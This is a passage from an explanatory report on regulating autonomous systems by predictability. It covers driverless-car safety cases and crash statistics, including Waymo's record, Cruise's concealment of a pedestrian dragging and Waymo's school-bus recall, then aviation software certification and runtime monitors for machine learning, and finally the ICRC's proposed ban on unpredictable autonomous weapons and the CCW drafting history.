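The regulation also requires the car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling hazards. They must test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on its performance after release. They must also write a safety case to show that the car is free from unreasonable risk.

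Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in American cities, where drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. One small part of its safety case might look like this:

- Claim: the car stays still until the bus switches off its red lights and folds in its stop sign.
- Argument: the car recognises the signals, and its software ranks the duty to wait above any reason to keep moving.
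- Evidence: thousands of simulated stops, and a record of every school bus the fleet has met on the road.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the regulation sets no single score that a car must reach. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a leader of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A regulator can't list everything a car will meet in a city, and a manufacturer could tune its software to any list it knew in advance. But a safety case is only as good as the people who review it, and they depend heavily on the manufacturer for information.

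### How many miles it takes to prove safety

A company could try to prove that its cars are as safe as human drivers by driving them until it has enough data. Collecting enough data to compare death rates takes a very long time.

Suppose deaths occur at random, at an average rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *λ*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

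(1 − *λ*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*λn*)

This is also the chance that a fleet no safer than *λ* would get through *n* miles without a death by luck. To be confident at level *C* that the fleet is safer than *λ*, the company needs that chance to be no more than 1 − *C*:

exp(−*λn*) = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *λ*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a confidence level of 95 percent. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the formula gives 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

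That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Proof also takes more miles where roads are safer. In Great Britain about five people die per billion vehicle miles, less than half the American rate, so the formula requires about 600 million miles without a death. Careful drivers presumably kill fewer people than average ones, so using them as the standard would raise the figure further. Strictly speaking, a major software update would restart the count.

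Less serious crashes can be assessed over far fewer miles because *n* is inversely proportional to *λ*. In the cities where Waymo operates, its human benchmark per million miles is 0.21 crashes involving a serious injury or death and 3.77 involving any injury. The formula requires about 14 million miles for the first and only 800,000 for the second. A fleet is unlikely to drive that far without any injury, so researchers normally count crashes and compare rates, but the precision of the comparison still depends mainly on the number of crashes. A count of *k* crashes has a standard deviation of about √*k* from chance alone. At two standard deviations, a count of 100 is therefore uncertain by roughly 20 percent either way, and a count of 4 by roughly 100 percent.

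Minor crashes predict deaths well only if the two tend to rise and fall together. A car might avoid nearly every scrape in a car park but occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour. Its injury figures could look excellent for years before the deaths showed up in the statistics.

The British government considered a numerical target and rejected it for similar reasons. Trials in Britain will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time, and crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The police records that would supply the human benchmark also have gaps. So the government will judge a car's behaviour before authorising it, and report on the fleet's safety every year afterwards.

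### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of all passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the human figures for the districts where its own cars drive most.

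Waymo's cars had 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes involving any injury, and the reduction varied with the type of crash.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
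| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving one vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With motorcycles | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes. The table includes every crash regardless of fault, and even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Some of the 88 may have happened because a Waymo stopped when the driver behind didn't expect it to, which the fifth British principle is meant to prevent. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so its figures can't show how many.

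Three serious crashes is a small count, but the difference is too large to be luck. Allowing for chance in that count, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in the same distance. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, so it does not apply to Waymo, whose total is close to that distance but whose cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a man in another car.

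Waymo is assessing its own safety, which is a reason for caution, but it takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the federal government, publishes the data for others to check, and uses peer-reviewed methods. It also adjusts for the 32 percent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That adjustment is debatable, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

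The limited range of roads is a more serious problem. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The five areas also get little snow. The record therefore gives a known failure rate only for city streets in mild weather, and a regulator in Glasgow would need more evidence. It also combines every version of the software Waymo has used, so it is little help in judging whether last month's update made the cars better or worse.

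The human group includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so it isn't the one in British law either. Waymo would like to compare itself with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. To beat Waymo's rate, they would need to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver, which is hard to believe because other people crash into careful drivers too. A study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, found that comparing Waymo only with newer cars, which have better safety equipment, barely changed the result. On city streets, then, Waymo's cars are clearly safer than the average driver and very likely safer than a careful one, but a regulator can't infer anything about another company's cars from this.

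### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull the car over, which would often be sensible after a minor bump. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

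A human driver might also have hit the pedestrian. But Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human would have realised the car had struck something and would not have driven on without checking. Here we can clearly judge a single event against the human benchmark without statistics.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after such a crash. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without human drivers at the time, so by the same formula its chance of having such a collision was between 5 and 39 percent. Road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault in advance. A safety case reviewer might have found it by asking what the car does if someone is underneath it.

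Cruise's own conduct was a separate failure. Its staff met regulators the next day and did not mention the dragging. They meant to let a video show it, but connection problems disrupted some of the showings, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw only the part up to the first stop. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators but found no plan to deceive them.

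The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the misrepresentation. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

An update could correct the driving error in every car, but the concealment was harder to repair because regulators who rely on safety cases and monitoring need companies to report failures. If a company hides its worst failures, its reported failure rate is wrong, and so is any argument based on it. This is a good reason for the British Act to make withholding safety information a crime, whether or not the car was at fault.

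### Waymo and the school buses

In mid-September 2025, Waymo installed a software release across most of its fleet that changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove past it to clear the way. In the safety case sketched earlier, the car would still have recognised the signals, but its software no longer gave waiting priority over every reason to keep moving.

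All 3,067 driverless cars with the software release had the same fault, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). This correlated error across the fleet came from an update that was supposed to improve the cars.

The repair also reached the whole fleet quickly. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. The company installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. No authority could retrain that many human drivers in twelve days. By 17 November the fault had led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The formal recall followed in December, and no car had to go to a garage.

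Waymo and the Austin school district still disagree about whether the software update worked. Waymo said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, but the district reported five more incidents in November, after the company said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's lawyers said that in one case a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to Michigan Public (2025). By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

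In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the repair (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

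At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. No change to the car's predictions would have prevented that, so a safety case has to cover the people who assist the car as well as its software.

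Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. The Waymo did no worse than the average driver on that street, and it stopped before passing, but it failed to meet the standard of a careful and competent driver. The choice of human benchmark matters a great deal when dangerous behaviour is common.

None of these violations appears in Waymo's crash figures, because nobody was hit. A fleet can have an excellent crash record and still do something that could eventually kill a child. The British Act requires both an acceptable level of safety and an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, so a regulator would have grounds to act before the first collision.

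While engineers looked for causes, Waymo could have kept its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, a simpler precaution that would have worked whatever the cause was. An email in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that the school district asked Waymo to do this and that NHTSA asked the company whether it would.

### Staying off the freeway

California imposed a limit of this kind in November 2026, when its DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. No one was hurt, but the DMV considered the cars an "imminent hazard" to people working on the road.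 Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It was still working on a permanent repair later that month.

On the same day, Waymo issued a second recall, this one over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already installed the update for this recall.

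The British principles would allow the same approach as California's ban, because a car may drive itself only within the limits of its design. Bounding behaviour in this way is most useful where nobody has measured a failure rate. Within those limits, none of the ten principles requires a car to make the same manoeuvre twice. One car may wait behind a delivery van while another pulls around it, and both can be driving well.

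The rules do require knowledge of how often and how badly the cars fail, but that knowledge comes in stages. Before a car goes on the road, the company has to argue from tests and simulations that the car will be as safe as a careful driver. Afterwards, the regulator can check that argument against the fleet's record. Waymo could not learn from 271 million miles on city streets how its cars would behave at a closed freeway lane, so it will need evidence from freeways to argue for letting them back on the freeway.

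## Aircraft software and the pilots beside it

An airliner's flight software has to behave predictably, though its two pilots can't fully do so. Regulators approve the software in detail before it flies. They license the pilots, then keep training and checking them throughout their careers. Software and pilots fail in different ways, and aviation has decades of experience with both. These are reasons to regulate them differently, although critics of predictability rules could call that a double standard, since both control the same aircraft.

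### How regulators approve flight software

Engineers first list the ways a system could fail, such as losing every altitude display at once, and rank each one by its effect. Guidance for large airliners gives each rank a maximum average probability. The rank also normally determines the software level, which sets how strict the development process must be.

| Failure condition | Effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level |
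|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or pilots too overloaded to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Possible injuries, or much more work for the pilots | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

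Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from past accidents. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk from aircraft systems equally among them. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft.

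Software fails because someone made a mistake in specifying or writing it, not because it wears out like a pump, and there is no accepted way to calculate the probability of such mistakes at these levels. Regulators rely instead on development assurance, which The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines as processes that give confidence that a system does its job without unacceptable unintended behaviour. The main standard for software is DO-178C, from 2011.

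DO-178C requires developers to trace requirements to code. Suppose one requirement is that a warning sounds if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Developers break this into detailed requirements and link each one to the code that carries it out. A reviewer can start from the code and work back to the requirement. Developers have to justify or remove any code that they can't trace to a requirement.

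They then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run, called structural coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough for the gear warning: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Only the first should sound the warning. If tests from the requirements never reach some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

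Determinism matters most in timing and memory. A flight control computer repeats its calculations many times a second, so developers have to show that it finishes each round in time even under the heaviest load. Seat-back entertainment software doesn't have to meet this standard.

All this shows that the code meets its requirements, but the requirements can be wrong. The software on Lion Air Flight 610 pushed the nose down as designed. Boeing had rated a malfunction of that software as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond quickly. The software's approval depended on that prediction, which proved wrong.

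### Why testing can't establish the rate

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained why nobody can simply measure such a low failure rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The formula used earlier for self-driving cars, with hours in place of miles, gives the failure-free testing needed for 95 percent confidence:

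*n* = −ln(0.05) / 0.000000001 ≈ 3 billion hours

A thousand test rigs running day and night would take about 340 years. If the testing revealed a fault, the developers would have to correct it and start the testing again.

Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But confirming that the failures are independent would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to avoid. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models from unconnected companies share mistakes in much the same way.

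The most critical flight software therefore enters service without anyone having measured its failure rate down to the target. Regulators accept it because people can read the design and check it against the requirements. Nobody has proved that following DO-178C produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. The best evidence for the standard is that investigators have rarely blamed accidents on code that failed to implement its requirements.

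### Making pilots predictable enough

No one can trace a pilot's decision to a line of code, so airlines and regulators reduce variation in what pilots do in other ways. To fly an airliner, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for that type of aircraft, which involves a course and a simulator test. Standard procedures then set out who does what, in which order and often in which words. Many judges hated the sentencing grid, but standard procedures have an obvious benefit for pilots. Two who met an hour ago can fly together, and each can notice when the other departs from the procedure.

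Pilots also return to the simulator regularly, often every six months, to handle emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. An examiner can see whether a pilot still responds correctly, even though a regulator can't inspect her reasoning.

The second pilot provides a further check, monitoring the instruments while the other flies and speaking up about mistakes. This works because two people often make different mistakes, whereas two computers running the same program would both have any fault in it. Airlines try to prevent both pilots from failing at once, and many have them eat different meals so that one bad dish can't make both ill. The pilots can still make the same mistake because they learned the same procedures. A junior pilot may also hesitate to correct a captain, so airlines train crews to challenge each other.

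Some procedures require pilots to climb away and try again if the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point on the approach. Crews sometimes land anyway, which airlines can discover from recorded flight data. A limit in working software doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to follow it.

Airlines don't want pilots to be completely predictable, because no procedure covers everything. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has promoted training that prepares crews to recognise and manage unexpected situations. EASA says the training, part of a global safety initiative, is meant to "maximise learning and minimise formal checking". So regulators tolerate some variation between pilots in return for judgement in situations that nobody planned for. Critics who ask for the same tolerance for a machine need to identify a benefit of this kind.

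The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refuses to treat AI as another pilot. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) has a principle called "Avoid Personification", under which AI can perform autopilot functions but can't be a copilot. The FAA gives two reasons. First, moving a task from a pilot to a machine also moves responsibility to the machine's designer, and talking about AI as if it were a person obscures this. Second, such talk encourages pilots to expect human-like malfunctions, when the real ones are "notably different". The Food and Drug Administration's proposal to examine medical AI as if it were a clinician starts from nearly the opposite idea, though both agencies would require evidence before use.

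### How machine learning gets on board

Manufacturers want machine learning for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as recognising obstacles in poor visibility. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why the usual certification methods don't fit. A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers that it learns from data, and engineers can't link each number to a requirement. Structural coverage becomes meaningless because every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage.

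The main obstacle is that reviewers cannot read a network and tell what it will do with an input that nobody has tested. Lack of repeatability is a lesser problem. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a page about the European standards body's working group on AI, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". But a network gives the same output for the same input if its learned numbers stay fixed and the computer runs them the same way each time. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, write that such models also respond consistently to similar inputs. That is too strong, since they acknowledge that models can be sensitive to small variations.

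EASA's answer is learning assurance, which examines how the developer produced the model. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will work and shows that the data represent them. It tests the model on data kept out of training and estimates how well the results will carry over to new inputs. The developer must also record how it made each version and show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware did not degrade the model's behaviour.

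EASA's early guidance excluded machine learning from level A and B software. It accepted only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and required the learning to finish before the model entered service. According to EASA (2026), AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI, which adapt the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. They cover AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, by Avionics and Testing Innovations, explains that they also cover unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled answers. They exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September,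 according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. A draft concept paper that EASA released in June explores reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, but it is only guidance.

The FAA has started with individual products. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that stay fixed in service, because those regulations require a system to do its job safely without prescribing how. Its detailed software guidance is not adequate, so the FAA agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide. In one early case, Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins documented the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA accepted this approach at level D. This was a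 sensible first case because the pilot can ignore the recommendation, but we can learn little from it about software that controls the aircraft.

The FAA's roadmap sets out plans rather than rules. In 2024 the agency thought shared methods for highly critical fixed models might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research up to September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

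Both regulators are also involved in a joint industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft limited to supervised learning and to levels C and below. The first edition excludes information security, human factors and models that keep learning in service. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date has slipped from June to the end of December 2026. In late October EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft.

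The draft judges a model largely by whether its performance meets set thresholds, which brings aviation closer to relying on a known failure rate. Under this approach, it makes sense to limit models to level C. Supporting a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 simulators could complete in around four months. They would need 34 years for level B. Simulated hours count only if they resemble real flights, and the standard's drafters attribute the limit to the technology's novelty, not to this calculation. But the calculation suggests that more experience alone won't justify levels A and B, and that developers will also need some way to reason about a model beyond testing it.

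Learning in flight is excluded for now because the model would no longer be the version that was tested. Each aircraft's copy could also change differently. The FAA gives this research a lower priority and suggests that such systems might need active monitoring or "recurrent certification". That would be much like a pilot's regular return to the simulator, and it would make sense for the same reason, since pilots and these systems both keep changing after they qualify.

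### A simple monitor for a learned component

Engineers don't always have to predict everything a model will do. With runtime assurance, a simple program monitors the model and hands control to a backup if the aircraft gets too close to danger.

Suppose a neural network controls an airliner's descent to save fuel, and may choose a different path on each flight. The designers decide that, until the final approach, the aircraft must stay at least 1,000 feet above the ground. Several times a second, the monitor calculates how much height the aircraft would lose before the backup could level it off:

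height lost = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Here *t* is the longest delay before the backup takes effect, *v* is the fastest descent the aircraft could reach during that delay, and *a* is the upward acceleration the backup can reliably produce. If *v* is 50 feet per second, *t* is 2 seconds and *a* is 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft would lose 100 + 156 = 256 feet. Over flat ground, the monitor therefore has to take over by 1,256 feet. At half that rate of descent, it could take over as low as 1,089 feet.

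The network's behaviour can vary freely above those heights. The monitor is short enough for developers to trace every line to a requirement and test it to level A. It limits the network's behaviour without requiring it to be repeatable, as the 10 mg limit does for the drug-dosing model, except that the monitor's limit changes with the aircraft's motion.

The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety shouldn't fly the aircraft all the time. In this example, the backup can only level off and climb, so it would never reach the airport. The agency also asks how anyone can be confident that the monitor's model of danger is right and that the backup will work. These questions are harder to answer because the formula's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the height reading and the assumed acceleration.

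The network's failure rate still matters. If its failures force the backup to step in once every 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup together must fail less than once in a million interventions to keep crashes below one per billion hours. That calculation is too optimistic if one faulty sensor can mislead the network and the monitor at the same time. EASA's early guidance doesn't let developers apply a lower assurance level to a learned component just because it is part of a larger system.

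The main limitation is that designers have to specify the unsafe states in advance, in terms the monitor can measure. Height above the ground is easy to specify, but a monitor that checks only height could trigger a climb into the path of another aircraft. If a learned camera system mistakes a taxiway for a runway, a monitor can catch the error only with independent information, such as a satellite position and an airport map. A general-purpose language model may have no equivalent of a minimum height, because nobody can fully list its harmful answers.

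## The proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants to make unpredictable autonomous weapons unlawful. This goes further than aviation regulation, which keeps software out of critical roles until its developers can show that it will behave as required. The ICRC proposed the ban in a position paper (ICRC, 2021). The fullest legal case for it is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. That paper calls for a treaty to prohibit any autonomous weapon whose design means that its effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

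The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. It strikes when its sensors detect a match for a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank. Such a weapon doesn't need AI, so a landmine qualifies. The ICRC is worried about a weapon's effects, which can be hard to predict even when the weapon behaves the same way every time. An anti-personnel mine explodes whenever someone steps on it, but the soldier who buries it can't know whether that will be an enemy next week or a child in ten years.

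Most autonomous weapons in use today are easier to justify than mines. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a human operator can usually intervene. The ICRC would allow such uses, with limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It would also ban any autonomous weapon that targets people, however predictable the weapon is.

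### Why a commander has to foresee the effects

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs fighting in wars, already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A separate rule bans indiscriminate attacks, which an army can carry out with perfectly ordinary weapons by shelling a town without aiming. The ICRC argues from these rules roughly as follows:

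1. Before an attack, the people planning it must check that the target is military, judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions.
2. Only people can make these judgements, because the law places no duties on machines.
3. Nobody chooses the individual targets of an autonomous weapon after activating it. The commander therefore has to judge every strike it might make in advance, for the whole area and the whole time it is active.
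4. A commander who can't understand or predict what the weapon will do can't make that judgement, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing".

On this reasoning, accountability depends on predictability. Under product liability law, a court can make a manufacturer pay for harm that nobody foresaw, but the law of war mostly judges a commander's decision by what she could reasonably have expected when she made it. An attack that kills civilians may therefore be lawful, and a reckless attack may be unlawful even if it kills nobody. If nobody could have predicted what the weapon would do, a court can still condemn the decision to launch it, but it has no forecast of civilian harm to compare with the military advantage.

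For the third step, the ICRC wants "any and all possible strikes" to be lawful. This sounds impossible to satisfy, but the ICRC softens it by asking commanders to account for reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances.

The ICRC is less convincing on swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with each other. It says that predictions about complex swarms have to rest on probability distributions, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But artillery crews also rely on probabilities. A gunner may know only that half the shells will land within 100 metres of the aiming point, and the law has long accepted this because armies have measured it. A better test is whether someone has measured the swarm's behaviour in similar conditions, and whether that behaviour has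 stayed the same since. A swarm with fixed software might pass both parts of this test, but a weapon that keeps learning after launch fails the second.

### Which target, and what harm

A commander can be unsure which object a weapon will strike, or whether its effects will stay within lawful limits. Suppose she has a loitering munition searching for enemy air-defence radars. This type of drone circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it.

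In the first mission, eight identical radars are spread across an empty desert, and the drone will destroy one of them. The commander has a one-in-eight chance of guessing which one, and she can't predict when the strike will happen. But all eight are military targets and no civilians are nearby, so every strike she can foresee is lawful.

The second mission has one enemy radar in a valley and one civilian weather radar. In tests under similar conditions, the drone chose the military radar 95 percent of the time. The commander can predict the target with much more confidence than in the first mission, but the drone has a 5 percent chance of destroying a civilian object. A rule that required her to know the target would favour the second mission, although it is more dangerous for civilians.

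The third mission goes wrong even though the drone recognises its target perfectly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to carry troops. The bus may be a lawful target at noon and full of commuters an hour later, but it looks the same to the drone. Greater accuracy or repeatability would not fix this, because the target profile stays the same when the bus's legal status changes. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

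The length of a mission matters too. Suppose that lorries which the drone would mistake for a radar cross the desert at random, once every 50 hours on average. The chance that at least one crosses during a mission of *t* hours is

1 − exp(−*t*/50)

That comes to 4 percent for a two-hour mission and 38 percent for a 24-hour one with the same drone. So a limit on time or area can make a weapon's effects much easier to predict without any change to its software. The law sets no maximum percentage. The risk a commander may take depends on the military advantage and on whether she could reduce the danger, but she needs a rough estimate of the percentage to judge whether the risk is allowed.

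If the drone's software could rewrite its own target profile in flight, she would have no such number. The ICRC's case for banning a type of weapon outright is strongest here, because shortening the mission may not help.

### How the wording changed

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on elements of a possible agreement. One point in dispute was whether the text should require predictability.

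| Version | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| An earlier draft | Effects that are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use" |
| December 2025 | Effects that those responsible for the weapons' use can have "adequately anticipated and controlled" |
| July 2026 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate |
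| 3 September 2026 | Adequate reliability, with predictability and traceability but no explainability |

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) also prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) reports that In den Bosch presented the changes to observers in an online meeting in January. Human Rights Watch asked for the earlier clause to be restored, arguing that all four qualities are essential to meaningful human control.

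Deleting traceability and explainability did more damage than deleting predictability. A speaker for Utrecht University later told the experts that the ability to anticipate a weapon's effects "essentially means predictability", which is surely right. But if a weapon keeps no usable record of what it detected and why it fired, investigators may be unable to tell a commander's bad decision from a software fault.

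The clause came back in the draft report of 7 July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 32 of that draft kept the ban on use where effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", and paragraph 39(c) required all four qualities. The ICRC thought the draft was good enough to start treaty negotiations, but it still wanted to add a ban on weapons that target people and to restore the rule, removed by the drafters, that limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

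Delegates argued over the terms in the first days of September. The British delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning and suggested referring only to explainability, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The next day's draft instead dropped explainability and kept the other two. In den Bosch said he had tried to clarify what the concepts required, because many delegations valued them and others did not accept them as agreed legal terms, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session.

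The United States still preferred to delete paragraph 39(c), though it was willing to work on the concepts, and Israel supported deletion. Türkiye wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably" before "predictable". Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that people can't anticipate a system's effects unless it is predictable. The Swiss delegate asked how a country could comply with the law, for example when assessing collateral damage, without predicting those effects. These exchanges, from a United Nations transcript of 3 September, suggest that much of the disagreement was about degree. Australia had already proposed the sensible standard of enough predictability to inform the human judgement that the law requires.

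"Adequately" is as vague as the AI Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy, and there may be no technical standards to define it for weapons. Armies are unlikely to publish their weapons' failure rates, so other governments would have trouble checking whether a weapon was predictable enough.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch presented it the following week and described a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He did not say whether the word "predictable" was still in the text after the final evening of talks. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

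The drafters had also removed a paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons they could not use lawfully. The ICRC's ban concerns a weapon's design, whereas paragraph 32 concerned only its use. A country could therefore build and store thousands of weapons whose effects it could not anticipate, and might be tempted to use them in a crisis.

Even the agreed wording may not bind states to anything they haven't already accepted. According to the United Nations, Türkiye put on record before the adoption that the text created no new legal obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had.

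### Soldiers and weapons

Türkiye's delegate also said that demanding absolute predictability would require a guarantee that "cannot be given for any complex system, human operator or otherwise". Critics of predictability rules make the same argument about doctors and judges.

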